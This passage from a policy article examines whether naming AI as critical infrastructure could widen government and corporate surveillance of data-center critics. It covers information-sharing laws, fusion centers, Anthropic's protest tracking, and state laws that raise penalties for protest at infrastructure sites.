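ARI also does not fully fit Boguslaw's description of the industry lobby, because it generally favors stricter regulation of AI companies. When it released the report, it said that protecting AI should not be left solely to "voluntary corporate measures," according to Justice in *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*. Still, AI companies would gain from some of what ARI wants, including faster permits and access to intelligence, so ARI could help the industry without working for it.

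ARI does not appear to have publicly answered the surveillance charge. The best reply available from its report is that no company can defend itself alone against a foreign government, and that officials need a way to warn companies about attacks. That is a good argument for sharing technical warnings, but it leaves open how officials would keep information about protesters out of the same channels.

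In an earlier article, Boguslaw warned that companies would get more intelligence from federal agencies and gain influence over what those agencies regard as a threat. He gave no example of this happening to AI critics, writing only that it was "not hard to imagine" officials branding civic opponents as extremists.

Some writing by supporters of data centers already makes his fear easier to understand. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge*, a July 2026 article from a foreign policy think tank, calls data centers critical infrastructure and suggests that growing public opposition may be the greatest risk to them. It attributes some of that opposition to China, Russia and Iran, but accepts that local worries about water, land and electricity bills are legitimate. The article doesn't call for surveillance. But if delaying a data center counts as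 a risk to critical infrastructure, so does voting for a moratorium like the one New York's governor had just signed.

### What information could move, and to whom

Companies already collect information on critics and give some of it to police. Boguslaw reported that the AI company Anthropic tracks protests near its offices and executives. Its security managers said on a podcast that an hour's warning of a rescheduled protest let them send an executive through a hotel's service entrance. An advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed activism, terrorism and crime among the subjects to investigate. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment.

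Anthropic also told San Francisco police about a man who had written to its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had chief executive Dario Amodei "in his sights." The man later said he was joking. The company refused to show police the messages, citing its own policy. Reporting such a message is reasonable, and neither the report nor the refusal depended on AI being named critical infrastructure.

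Other companies can buy similar information. The American Prospect's *Private Intelligence Firms Selling Dossiers on AI Data Center Critics* (2026) describes a March 2025 email in which RANE, a risk intelligence firm, offered to explain what was driving hostility to the technology sector and how companies could reduce the risk. In May 2026, RANE held a webinar on the coming backlash against technology.

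A designation could still make it more routine for companies to pass such material to the government. Suppose a security manager at a private company has a file on people who speak against its data center. She can already send it to a fusion center, and the First Amendment does not restrict her because her employer is private. If AI became a critical infrastructure sector, she would probably have a regular federal contact and an official meeting at which to raise her concerns. She might then send files she would otherwise have kept to herself.

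The 2015 law would not help her much, because a resident's speech at a hearing is not a technical sign of hacking. The 2002 law is more worrying. A list of peaceful speakers should not qualify, because the law covers information about actual or potential attacks on infrastructure and similar unlawful interference. But she could label the file as information about possible sabotage, and if DHS accepted the label, the public would have trouble getting the file through a records request. She could already try this, because the 2002 law uses the 2001 definition, not the president's list. A designation would make it easier to argue that her data center meets that definition.

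Naming AI as critical infrastructure would not change the legal limits on federal files about protected speech. But DHS intelligence officers may collect information to assess threats to infrastructure, and the designation would strengthen their claim that a dispute over a data center falls within that mission.

The government could also share information with companies. A bulletin like Philadelphia's might reach the security staff of every data center operator in the region, who could use it to prepare for a real threat, such as the comments about the site near Berwick. However, a company that learned who had posted the comments might also investigate those people privately or warn their employers, and the rules on police files would not stop it. ARI's proposal would give companies more intelligence about the risks to their sector, but ARI does not ask for the names of critics in its report.

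The clearest connection to the directives is the definition of terrorism that Bondi cited from the Homeland Security Act. It covers crimes "potentially destructive of critical infrastructure" even if they endanger nobody, provided the apparent aim is to intimidate civilians or influence the government. Wrecking the cooling system of an unstaffed data center to force a county to close it might not meet the criminal code's definition, which requires danger to human life, but could meet this one. Prosecutors can't charge anyone under the Homeland Security Act's definition, though it can affect which cases DHS treats as terrorism. Naming AI as critical infrastructure would make that definition easier to apply to data centers, but it still would not cover a march or a complaint about water.

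Past monitoring suggests that withholding the critical infrastructure designation from AI would not stop fusion centers from monitoring its critics. Pipelines belong to the energy sector, which has that designation, but fusion centers also wrote about protests at Tesla and critics of license plate cameras, where protecting a designated sector was not an obvious reason.

If Trump designates AI as critical infrastructure, he could limit the risk in the same memorandum by barring agencies and companies from sharing information about lawful speech through the new channels. That would not interfere with anything ARI says it wants.

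### State penalties for protest at infrastructure

State laws are more likely than a federal designation to affect protesters. Since 2017, roughly 20 states have created new crimes or raised penalties for trespassing on, damaging or disrupting infrastructure. Oklahoma passed one of the first of these laws after the protests against the Dakota Access Pipeline. Under that law, trespassing at a listed site can bring six months in jail, and damaging it can bring ten years. An organization that conspires with the offender can be fined ten times as much, up to $1 million.

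Other states went further. In Montana, serious damage to critical infrastructure can bring 30 years in prison. In 2018 Louisiana made entering a pipeline site without permission a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the pipeline is still under construction. Deputies soon used the law to arrest more than a dozen people at protests against the Bayou Bridge pipeline. The district attorney dropped those charges in 2021, after the protesters had faced a possible felony conviction for almost three years. Prosecutors seem to have won few convictions of peaceful protesters under these laws, so much of the laws' effect may come from arrests and the wait for charges to be resolved.

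Legislators wrote most of the laws with oil, gas and electricity in mind. The early ones generally don't name data centers, but some are broad enough to include them. Iowa's law covers telecommunications and broadband facilities and the buildings that house them, and sets a maximum sentence of 25 years for sabotage. But the offender must intend to cause a substantial and widespread interruption of service, and someone blocking a construction entrance would not have that intent.

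These laws apply more easily to the equipment around a data center than to the data center itself. Many developers are building gas plants and substations next to their data centers, and state lists of critical infrastructure commonly include both types of facility. A protester could therefore face a heavier penalty for climbing the gas plant's fence than for climbing the data center's.

A federal designation would not amend any of these laws, because each state uses its own definition of critical infrastructure. But it could give legislators a reason to add data centers, much as they added pipelines after Standing Rock. For someone planning a sit-in at a construction site, that would be a bigger change than anything in ARI's report, because a law like Louisiana's could turn a trespassing ticket into a felony charge.
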